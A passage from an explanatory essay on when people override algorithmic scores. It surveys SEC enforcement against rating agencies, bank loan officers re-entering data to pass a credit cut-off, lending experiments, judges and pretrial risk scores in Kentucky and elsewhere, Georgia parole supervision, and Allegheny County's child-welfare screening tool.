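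After the 2017 decision, the Supreme Court held in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that people in Duka's position were entitled to a new hearing before a different judge. Duka gave up that right and settled in December 2018 without admitting or denying the findings. The final order again found negligence and imposed the same $7,500 penalty that Grimes had.

The outcome shows that the law has little to do with how lenient a rating is. If the eight reports had clearly described the blended constant, there would have been no disclosure violation, but investors' cushions would have been just as thin. Disclosure would still have helped investors, because those who knew about the new constant could have recalculated the coverage ratios or demanded a higher yield. Anyone relying on the old description would have thought that the new AAA bonds had passed the same test as earlier ones.

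### Kroll and DBRS

Kroll Bond Rating Agency had a problem closer to Morningstar's. The SEC (2020) found that its analysts could make adjustments that materially affected commercial mortgage ratings. It also found that Kroll did not require analysts to use an analytical method for deciding when and how to adjust, or to record their reasons. Kroll paid $1.25 million without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to review its procedures.

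This order went beyond demanding disclosure. By objecting to the lack of any analytical method, the SEC implied that an agency must give its analysts some standard for their adjustments. It let Kroll choose the standard, which probably reconciles the order with the ban on regulating methods. An agency could presumably comply with a generous standard if it wrote the standard down and its analysts followed it.

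The SEC (2023) found that DBRS, another medium-sized agency, had systematically adjusted credit enhancement levels in some commercial mortgage deals between July 2019 and November 2022 in ways its published methods did not describe. Unlike Meehl's broken leg, which was an exception to a table that otherwise held, an adjustment that analysts make routinely is part of the method, so an investor who reads only the published method has the wrong formula.

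In three other deals, each backed by a single property or a single borrower, DBRS told investors that it was using its existing method but used a key element of a proposed one that it had not yet approved. The new approach may have been an improvement, as at S&P in 2011, but DBRS committed a violation by misdescribing its method to investors.

DBRS paid $2 million over these findings without admitting or denying them. It paid another $6 million under a separate order, whose findings it admitted, for failing to keep employees' text messages. Employees, including senior staff, had used the messages to discuss ratings and adjustments to the model's results. In 2022, at least nineteen analytical employees wiped their company phones when DBRS replaced them, on the company's instructions and with its compliance department's approval. Kroll admitted similar failures to keep text messages and paid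 $4 million, more than three times its earlier penalty for uncontrolled adjustments.

The missing messages are a serious gap because a rating file can contain the model's result, the adjustment and a respectable reason, while the conversation that led to the adjustment took place on a phone. Another SEC rule requires agencies to keep a record explaining material differences between a model's result and the final rating. That rule works for overrides of the output, as at DBRS, but is less useful when analysts change the stresses first, as the SEC alleged at Morningstar, because the model's result then matches the rating.

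These cases show that analysts' discretion over commercial mortgage ratings could remain large and poorly documented years after Congress required internal controls. They do not show how common such adjustments are, because the SEC chose whom to pursue. The SEC also did not set out to test whether the adjusted ratings were less accurate.

### Examinations since then

SEC staff must examine every registered rating agency at least once a year and review whether it follows its own methods. There were ten such agencies at the end of 2024. In the examinations that ended in September 2024, staff paid particular attention to commercial property. Many loans from 2013 and 2014 were coming due when interest rates were higher and offices emptier, and staff checked whether certain agencies followed their methods when rating and monitoring commercial property debt. They also looked at how agencies developed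 and validated their models.

Adherence to the model matters more in a weak property market, but it is also harder to judge. Some agencies told the staff that office buildings were difficult to value because so few had been sold. An analyst who departs from the model's valuation may have good local knowledge, but a supervisor has few sales to check it against.

British regulation has moved in the same direction. The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed a sample of rating agencies to see whether they applied their methods consistently and had effective controls (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes results of CRA multi-firm review*, 2026). It read the agencies' rating files and control reviews as well as their written procedures, so it could notice where analysts departed from the published method.

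Outsiders have less chance of noticing this in private ratings, which an agency gives to the issuer or to selected investors and does not publish. Insurers increasingly hold debt with such ratings, which can determine how much capital an insurer must hold. Small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and the SEC's staff name Egan-Jones and Kroll as the largest providers, followed by DBRS. Nobody outside the agencies could repeat Griffin and Tang's comparison for these ratings, because the public does not see even the final grade.

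## Bank loan officers and internal credit scores

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes a bank whose loan officers could not override its credit model. An officer typed in an applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anyone rated worse than a fixed cut-off. Officers could not add their own opinion or change the model's settings. But they did enter the data, one of the four ways around a model described earlier, and they could score the same applicant as often as they liked.

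### A cut-off that nobody could override

The researchers identify the bank only as a major European one, but its ratings included a score from Schufa, a German credit bureau. Their data cover 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 officers at more than 1,000 branches between May 2008 and June 2010. The rating combined five scores. Four covered the Schufa record, personal characteristics such as age, and the applicant's history of accounts and loans with the bank, and officers had little room to alter them. The fifth, the financial score, depended on income, expenses, assets and debts, and was much easier to influence.

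Officers earned a salary and a bonus of up to 25% of it. They received a fee for every loan they made, and the fee was slightly higher for applicants with better ratings. The average fee was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch, so officers gained mainly by getting applicants past the cut-off. Defaults did not affect the bonus, because another department took over each loan once the officer had made it. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the European economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' targets unchanged.

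On 4 May 2009 one officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch short of approval. Eleven minutes later the officer raised the income to €1,950, which didn't change the rating, and then cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer manually rejected this version and tried debts of €19,000. When the rating went back to 12, the officer returned to €10,000 and made the loan. The last four entries took less than two minutes. An honest correction could explain one change to the debts, but it is unlikely to explain raising them to €19,000 and then returning them to €10,000.

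Officers scored each application 1.83 times on average, and scored one application 69 times. The average jumped just above the cut-off. When the cut-off was 14, applications with a first rating of 14 were scored 2.09 times on average, and those with a first rating of 15 were scored 3.23 times. After the cut-off moved to 11, the jump occurred between first ratings of 11 and 12, where the average rose from 1.93 to 2.76.

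At the cut-off rating, loans that had taken more than two entries defaulted within a year more often than loans that had taken one or two (12.1% versus 7.1% before January 2009, and 10.1% versus 7.8% afterwards). At better ratings, where an officer had little to gain from another attempt, the number of entries made no consistent difference to defaults. The pattern should not depend so much on the cut-off if retries were honest corrections, or if riskier people had more complicated applications.

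Other details point to manipulation. The first rating helped predict default, but the improvement between the first and last entries did not. Accurate corrections should have had some predictive value. Defaults were higher when the entries followed one another quickly, and when officers had lowered the debts or expenses they entered. Officers needed documents to add income or assets, but they could lower a customer's debts by leaving some out.

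The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), reports that manipulation was widespread among officers and that those with low sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Yet anyone comparing the final ratings with the loans would have found that officers always obeyed the cut-off.

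### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose some of an applicant's details are debatable, such as how much overtime pay to count as income. If each attempt at entering them has a 0.2 probability of passing the cut-off, and the officer may make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The cut-off then stops about one in three such applicants instead of four in five.

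Passing also becomes a weaker sign that an applicant is sound. Suppose that half of the borderline applicants are sound and pass a single entry with probability 0.4, while the other half are risky and pass with probability 0.1. After one entry each, 20% of those who pass are risky. With up to five independent entries each, 92% of the sound applicants and 41% of the risky ones pass, so 31% of those who pass are risky.

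In practice, retries are not independent, because every entry describes the same person. Some applicants are so far from the cut-off that no believable set of details would pass. If half of the applicants can never pass and the other half have a 40% chance on each entry, the average chance of passing is still 20% on a single entry, but it rises to only 46% over five entries. At the bank, about 16% of the applications that failed on the first entry had passed by the last one.

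For applicants close to the cut-off, a calculation that treats each attempt as independent can underestimate the chance of passing. An officer learns from each rejection and adjusts the details to help the applicant pass, so a later attempt can be almost certain to succeed. The officer is then limited more by how far they dare to change the figures than by how many attempts the system allows. A rule that permitted only two entries would do little to stop an officer who already knew which figures would pass. Consistent with this, Berg and colleagues found more defaults among loans from officers who had recently used the scoring system most, even after accounting for the number of entries. They suggest that practised officers needed fewer attempts.

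### Suppliers who could adjust the recommendation

These results are a reason not to let loan officers influence a score at all, but a randomized experiment found that discretion improved credit decisions. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B for this study, *Machine + Man*. Credit2B is a platform for companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. It used a neural network to predict whether a customer would pay on time, then used the prediction to calculate a score between 0 and 100 and recommend a credit line. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so it could hardly investigate each one itself.

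On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers received a slider that let them raise or lower each recommended credit line, with instructions to use their "expertise and private information". The others saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment. Many suppliers' internal rules required a Credit2B report before they could approve credit. Moving the slider changed the credit line in the report itself, so an employee could depart from the model and still have the required report on file.

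The control group did not follow the model exactly either. Across the sample, actual credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. After the slider was introduced, this gap grew by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider did not lend noticeably more in total, but they made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

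Customers paid better, although this would have looked like leniency to someone who saw only the scores. The share of credit not paid on time fell by 13% more than in the control group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. Customers' average score from Experian, an outside credit bureau, rose by two to three points more than the control group's.

The improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least information. The slider made no clear difference to payment for listed companies or for private companies on social media. This fits the earlier condition for a helpful override, so the case for discretion may weaken as models use more kinds of data.

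The slider made payment worse among customers for whom many suppliers competed. The suppliers may have been too eager to keep these customers, or they may have accepted more risk in return for sales, which the model did not consider. Costello and colleagues favour the second explanation, because orders grew by 68% more at suppliers with the slider. That difference is surprisingly large, given that these suppliers' total credit had hardly changed, and the data don't show whether the orders came from the contested customers.

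The researchers could follow payments for only two months after the first adjustments, and they did not register their subgroups in advance. They also compared more discretion with less, so the experiment does not show how the model would have performed on its own.

### Loan officers with machine-learning scores

More recent experiments suggest that overrides help most when they are rare. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had people evaluate loan applications with an algorithm, and the joint decisions were better than those of either alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse.

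Some evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. This helped them choose the right recommendations to override, especially when the factors seemed inconsistent with one another, but it did not make them override much more often. Most of the benefit came from approving good borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected.

In a randomized experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that algorithmic decisions led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% fewer defaults than decisions people made without the algorithm. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on complex and risky ones, and the gap was wider at thresholds where they were likely to have a conflict of interest.

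That advantage may depend on stable conditions. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared car loans on either side of credit-score thresholds at which lenders switched towards automatic decisions. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automatic and human decisions led to similar default rates. Once the pandemic began, the automatic loans defaulted more often. Human underwriters had responded by making smaller, shorter loans, while the models still relied on pre-pandemic data.

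Khoei argues that the underwriters could anticipate layoffs in the worst-hit industries and discount credit scores that looked too good because lenders had let borrowers postpone payments. This is like Meehl's broken leg, except that it happened to a large share of borrowers at once. Lenders that used both methods sent only slightly more applications to people, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring was slow. Human judgement is therefore hard to add in an emergency if a lender has already given up most of its underwriters.

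Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company used only its model from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought back loan officers to make the final decision. The model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and can change any of these recommendations.

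In 18,490 loans from 2024, officers lent 27% more than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer. The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions raised profit per loan by about 9%, but reduced it on 43% of the loans.

The average gain is weak evidence for human judgement because nobody could observe what would have happened under the model's terms. The researchers assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on a smaller loan. Under that assumption, larger loans look more profitable almost automatically, because this company almost always gets its principal back, partly by contacting borrowers' relatives.

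Officers added more value when their notes mentioned soft information, such as help from the borrower's family or an explanation for a lawsuit. The gain was about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent, depending on the measure. Officers added less value, by about 0.6 to 1 point, when there were signs of a conflict of interest, such as coming from the borrower's home town or having approved fewer loans than colleagues. They also did worse at the busiest hours.

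### Pay, inputs and records

The bank that Berg and colleagues studied differs from the suppliers on Credit2B in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why discretion hurt the bank and helped the suppliers. The evidence on pay is better, because some lenders changed how they paid their officers. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a bank that began paying some of its officers by loan volume. These officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The borrowers looked no different on paper, but their default rate rose by 24%.

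The officers produced this result without having to falsify anything, by giving more weight to hard information and overlooking unfavourable soft information. Their decisions became worse. The researchers' reconstruction of the bank's default model also lost its predictive power, much as Rajan and colleagues' model did when lenders sold more of their subprime loans.

The Chinese company changed its evaluations in the opposite direction. From July 2024 it explicitly counted the quality of the loans an officer had approved, including their default rate over the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues found that soft information then added more to profits and conflicts of interest did less damage, but tiredness and distrust of the algorithm did more damage. Better incentives therefore did not correct every kind of bad override. This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, and other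 things may have changed at the same time.

Giving loan officers more authority can make a bank's ratings more informative if it also makes the officers more responsible for the result. Many Chinese banks delegated lending authority to individual officers in 2002 and 2003. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that one bank's internal risk ratings then predicted loan outcomes better. The officers at the European bank, by contrast, had no authority over the cut-off and no stake in repayment.

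It also matters whether users can change the model's inputs. Officers at the European bank made slightly fewer retries for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers could not change. A supplier on Credit2B could not improve a customer's score by retyping the customer's debts, because the platform combined payment records from many suppliers with outside data. The slider changed the credit line but not the score. At the Chinese company, a separate customer officer collects the applicant's information, but this helps only if someone supervises that officer. Loan officers added less value when the customer officer worked in a remote area, where visits were expensive.

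Decision-makers also learned of losses at different speeds. A supplier can see within weeks that a customer has not paid. The supplier bears the loss itself, but Costello and colleagues could not observe how it paid the employees who set the credit lines. At the European bank, many defaults appeared within a year, but they did not affect the loan officer's bonus, so learning of them early gave the officer little incentive to lend more carefully.

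The European bank could have discovered the retries, because one of its risk-management systems stored every entry, although its official systems kept only the last. But the bank rarely used the full record, and officers generally didn't know it existed, so it couldn't deter them from retrying. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. The suppliers still got good results, so discretion can work without a log.

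Because the bank had a full record, it could have based its decisions on the first rating alone. But that would also have blocked honest corrections, and it would have stopped working once officers found out, because they could then have adjusted the figures before the first entry. A longer-lasting use of the record would be to identify officers whose applicants often pass on a later attempt, check those applicants' documents, and compare their default rates with those of similar applicants who passed the first time.

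## Judges and pretrial risk scores

In June 2011 Kentucky began advising its judges to release most defendants without money bail. A judge who wanted to set money bail for someone the state considered safe only had to give a brief reason over the telephone, and "flight risk" was enough. The loan officers at the European bank couldn't override their cut-off and had to work around it.

Bail sets the terms on which an arrested person can go home before trial. A pretrial risk score predicts whether the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends, not whether the defendant is guilty. Researchers call either outcome pretrial misconduct.

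*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes Kentucky's score, which was a checklist. A court employee interviewed the defendant and added up points for facts such as a past missed court date or another pending case. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the booking, the employee described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided within minutes. The employee could tell the judge the risk level but not the number of points.

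All this was in place before the reform. The new law made the risk level a compulsory part of the call and recommended against setting money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires choosing how much risk to accept, which the data can't settle. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been sparing only 32% of defendants from money bail. To match that practice, the state would have had to recommend against money bail only for scores below 4 points, instead of below 14. A judge who rejected the recommendation may therefore have believed the prediction but wanted to take less risk than the legislature did.

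### How the effect faded

In a 2018 study, the law professor Megan Stevenson measured how pretrial release changed after the reform. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of this gain had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

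If every judge had followed every recommendation, the share of defendants spared money bail would have risen by 58 points, from about 32% to 90%. The actual increase was less than a quarter of that at its peak, and only about a tenth by 2016.

An evaluation that stopped after the first year would have missed this decline. The cause is less clear. Overriding the score puts almost no burden on judges, so they could easily return to old habits. But Kentucky changed how it calculated the score at the end of June 2013, so judges may also have been reacting to a different score.

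### Recommendations as cover

Kentucky's judges could already hear defendants' risk levels before the reform, so Albright could use it to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. She used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases in which judges set no money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing.

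She also compared defendants with 13 points, who were labeled moderate risk, to those with 14, who were labeled high risk. The two groups were about equally risky. Before the reform, defendants with 13 points were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard a milder label and partly because defendants with 14 points more often had an earlier felony conviction. After the reform, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants with 14 points avoided money bail.

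Part of this increase could have come from the label, since some judges may not have asked about risk levels until the law required them to. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. After the reform, being labelled low instead of moderate raised the rate of lenient decisions by 9.9 points, only 2 points more than before. This implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases where they had not, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the line where the recommendation changes.

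Another check was limited to people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a score to see that these people are low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

The recommendation therefore changed decisions without telling the judges much that was new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that it protected judges from blame. The public can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well. In her model, a judge sets money bail when the expected blame for release exceeds the expected cost of detention.

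Suppose a judge would receive 10 units of blame for a visible mistake, and a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct. The expected blame for release is then 1.5 units. If money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge considers a detention as bad as 2 units of blame, setting bail is as bad as 1 unit, so the judge sets it. If the legislature recommends release and takes some of the blame, so that the judge would receive only 6 units for a mistake, the expected blame for release falls to 0.9 units. The judge then releases the same defendant, with the same estimate of the risk.

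Albright gives examples of judges and prosecutors who seem to have been in this position. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

The experiment is good evidence that recommendations matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because they shield judges from blame. Judges may have deferred to the legislature, or found it easier to accept a default than to state a reason against it. The blame explanation also doesn't easily account for the later fading of the effect, because a recommendation that protected a judge in 2012 should still have done so in 2016. Scores can also expose judges to blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025)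 points out that scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is easier to measure whether judges follow a risk score than whether they should. Overriding the score helps only if the judge has information the score lacks, and that information outweighs the judge's inconsistency and bias. This is hard to test in bail decisions because researchers can see whether released defendants are rearrested or miss court, but not what detained defendants would have done if released.

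Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 14 commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. An algorithm would also have released 80, those with the lowest risk scores, including ten whom the judge detained. Of the 70 whom both would have released, 9 committed misconduct. An unknown number of the ten the judge detained would also have done so, which puts the algorithm's rate between 11% and 24%, so the judge may have done much better or much worse than the algorithm.

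Assuming that the ten detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores doesn't help. The judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, and the researcher is trying to find out whether such reasons are any good.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem by studying a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's court runs day and night, and defendants come before whichever judge is on duty. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges is effectively random, so over many cases the judges see similar groups of defendants.

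Researchers can therefore use lenient judges' releases to learn about the defendants whom strict judges detain. If one judge releases almost everyone who scores below a certain level, the misconduct rate among those released shows how risky the whole group is. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

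The researchers estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8% among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, about 84% of the total. An algorithm that released exactly these people would have had that rate, so the researchers could compare it with the rate for a judge who released the same share. They repeated the calculation at other cut-offs to cover judges who released more or fewer people.

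Holding the release rate fixed matters because judges differ in strictness as well as skill. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but wants to detain more of them, will override many recommendations and still perform as well as the algorithm would at that lower release rate.

### Ninety per cent of judges

The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges could disagree for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

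Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. These are shares of judges, not of overrides, and even a judge who did worse overall will have made some good overrides.

The researchers also report that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random, but this finding is much less certain. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The extended line gives a rate of 14.7% if all defendants had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct, so the judges would have detained safer people than they released. A more flexible way of extending the line gives 13.5%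 overall, which implies a rate of about 2% for the detained. It seems unlikely that judges were so reliably wrong, so the method may understate how risky the detained defendants were.

The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable because it depends mostly on defendants with low scores, nearly all of whom were released by one judge or another. When the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for every possibility beyond it, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have done better than 95% of them.

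*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND, has broadly similar findings. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Recidivism did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. But judges in some areas followed the recommendations more often than judges in others, so the defendants may have differed too.

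### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not rate individual judges precisely, so they put every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm into one group and the rest into another. The better group probably includes some judges who also did worse, but its average misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's. The weaker group's average rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Judges' skill also seems to have lasted, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

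The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so deference to it does not explain their results. The two groups were also similar in experience, sex, race and political affiliation. The one clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with eight characteristics tested on only 62 judges, this could be a coincidence.

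Both groups also used the facts in the score in much the same way. They differed in how they used facts the score left out. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could read most of what the judges knew. The weaker judges were less likely than the others to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more likely to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

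The weaker judges also seem to have reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The algorithm recommended releasing most of the additional people detained. Given the margins of error, the difference between the groups is only suggestive. Across all judges, the fall was clear but soon reversed, which suggests that they had not learned something lasting about risk.

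In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to the defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances when deciding whether to impose money bail. The weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race.

The better judges may have succeeded partly because of the conditions they set for release. They set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. If those conditions kept defendants out of trouble, the judges reduced misconduct both by choosing well whom to release and by helping the people they released. The algorithm's estimated misconduct rate comes from defendants released under the whole court's usual mix of conditions, so it doesn't include any benefit from the better judges' different choices.

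### Parole officers in Georgia

This problem is worse in parole, where an override changes how closely an officer watches someone. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released from Georgia prisons between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state department that supervised them. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision above that. Officers could choose a different level.

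Among 8,352 cases near the cutoffs between supervision levels, officers followed the algorithm's recommendation in 6,157, chose stricter supervision in 1,254 and lighter supervision in 941. Within three years, police had rearrested 62% of the people whose officers followed the algorithm, 55% of those given stricter supervision and 63% of those given lighter supervision. Assamidanov and Powell take this as a sign that officers' expertise can improve on the algorithm.

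The figures don't support that conclusion. If closer supervision alone lowers rearrests by seven points, officers who chose people at random would have produced the same result. The groups also differed from the start, since people given stricter supervision had fewer drug and property arrests but more arrests for violence. The method relies on random assignment of officers to parolees to deal with such differences, but according to the paper, assignment in parole is often not random. A fair test of the officers' judgement would measure whether extra supervision helped the people they picked more than it would have helped others with the same score.

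The result for lighter supervision is more useful, if it holds up. Officers may have saved time on these 941 people without a clear increase in rearrests. But the same result could equally mean that the recommended level was too high for everyone near the cutoff.

### Judges near elections

Many American judges must win elections to keep their jobs, which gives them a personal reason to fear a visible mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, asked whether this pressure makes bail judges use an algorithm better. Their sample had 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017.

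Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they went back to normal soon afterwards. This fits Albright's idea of cover. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain has nobody to share the blame with, and an opponent can use the case in a campaign.

Misconduct changed little, and the researchers conclude that such elections do not lead to more effective use of the algorithm. But the test could easily have missed a small benefit. The algorithm recommended detention in only 20% of cases, according to the study's appendix. Suppose the release rate for these defendants fell by ten percentage points, and 30% of those newly detained would have committed misconduct. Misconduct across all cases would then fall by 0.6 percentage points, which is hard to detect with 17 judges. The study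 has firmer evidence that the algorithm's influence rose and fell with the election calendar while the judges' power to override it stayed the same.

Elections may also help explain how judges behaved in Kentucky. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* discusses how judges there ignored the risk assessment's recommendations, and argues that political pressure on judges stands in the way of criminal justice reform. Such pressure would account for judges' reluctance to release people, but not for why they became more reluctant again after 2011.

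### Aims that the score leaves out

All these studies measure decisions by what defendants did next, but a judge may care about other things. Releasing a mother with small children might be right even if she is slightly more likely to miss court than the next defendant, yet her release would count as a mistake when compared with a score that predicts only misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues have a partial answer, because the law in the city they studied requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. By that standard, a judge who releases riskier people for the sake of their families is making an error. The law does not show what judges were actually trying to achieve, so the researchers also tested several other possible aims.

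The judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The researchers so repeated the analysis separately for missed dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. With these weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

The weaker judges are unlikely to have given up accuracy to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. About a third of judges did have smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but the judges who were fairer in this sense also tended to be more accurate.

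To check whether judges deliberately favoured some kinds of defendant, the researchers also divided the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so a simple preference for, say, younger defendants can't be the main explanation. Judges may still have had a preference based on something missing from the data, such as who looks after the defendant's children, but that wouldn't explain why they became harsher for a few shifts after somebody else's violent crime.

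An algorithm built to serve the judges' aim may still be set to allow more or less misconduct than they would tolerate. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. They estimate that releasing everybody would free about 1,950 more people a year and bring $58 million in earnings and government benefits, supposedly without raising the misconduct rate. The second estimate relies on the doubtful figure of 14.7%, and even at a constant rate, releasing more people means more offences. But it suggests that deciding how many people to release, which a risk score cannot do, may matter more than ranking them better.

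The objection is much stronger in sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the use of risk scores in Virginia. The scores influenced judges, and the 2019 version of the paper reports that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives, and the researchers detected no improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

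Age is an obvious source of conflict between judges and risk scores. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a defendant's risk score, but a judge may blame a 19-year-old less than a 40-year-old for the same crime. A judge who gives the younger defendant a shorter sentence may know that the risk is higher. More accurate predictions would not change that decision, and if the young man commits another crime, that does not necessarily mean the judge misjudged him.

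## Child protection staff and a miscalculated risk score

Bail judges mostly made their decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm. When a software fault gave child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the wrong risk scores, the staff did better than the judges. Their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores they were shown.

The county runs a hotline for reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. State law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of physical or sexual abuse. For the rest, which mostly concern neglect, a call worker recommends whether to send an investigator. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), before call workers had a risk score, they chose to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

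### What the call worker saw

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version used county records on the children and adults named in a report, including past child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, mental health services and public benefits. One statistical model estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20.

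The call worker saw only the highest score for any child. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a child who scores 12 for removal and 15 for a further report, and a sibling who scores 7 and 11. The worker would see 15. This score did not reflect the caller's allegation, but the worker had heard it and could also look up the family's records.

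Hotline workers could disregard the score unless a child's removal score was 18 or more. In that case, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. Investigators never saw the score, so their findings are a useful check on the hotline workers' decisions.

### A fault in the database queries

After the launch, the county found that some of the tool's database queries had been returning zero when the true value was higher. A parent with several past child welfare cases could therefore appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

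De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

The researchers first checked whether the tool had changed decisions. Staff investigated about 45% of reports before and after its launch, probably because they had a limited number of investigators. But the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports that deserved the mandatory mark, and fell among reports with low and moderate scores.

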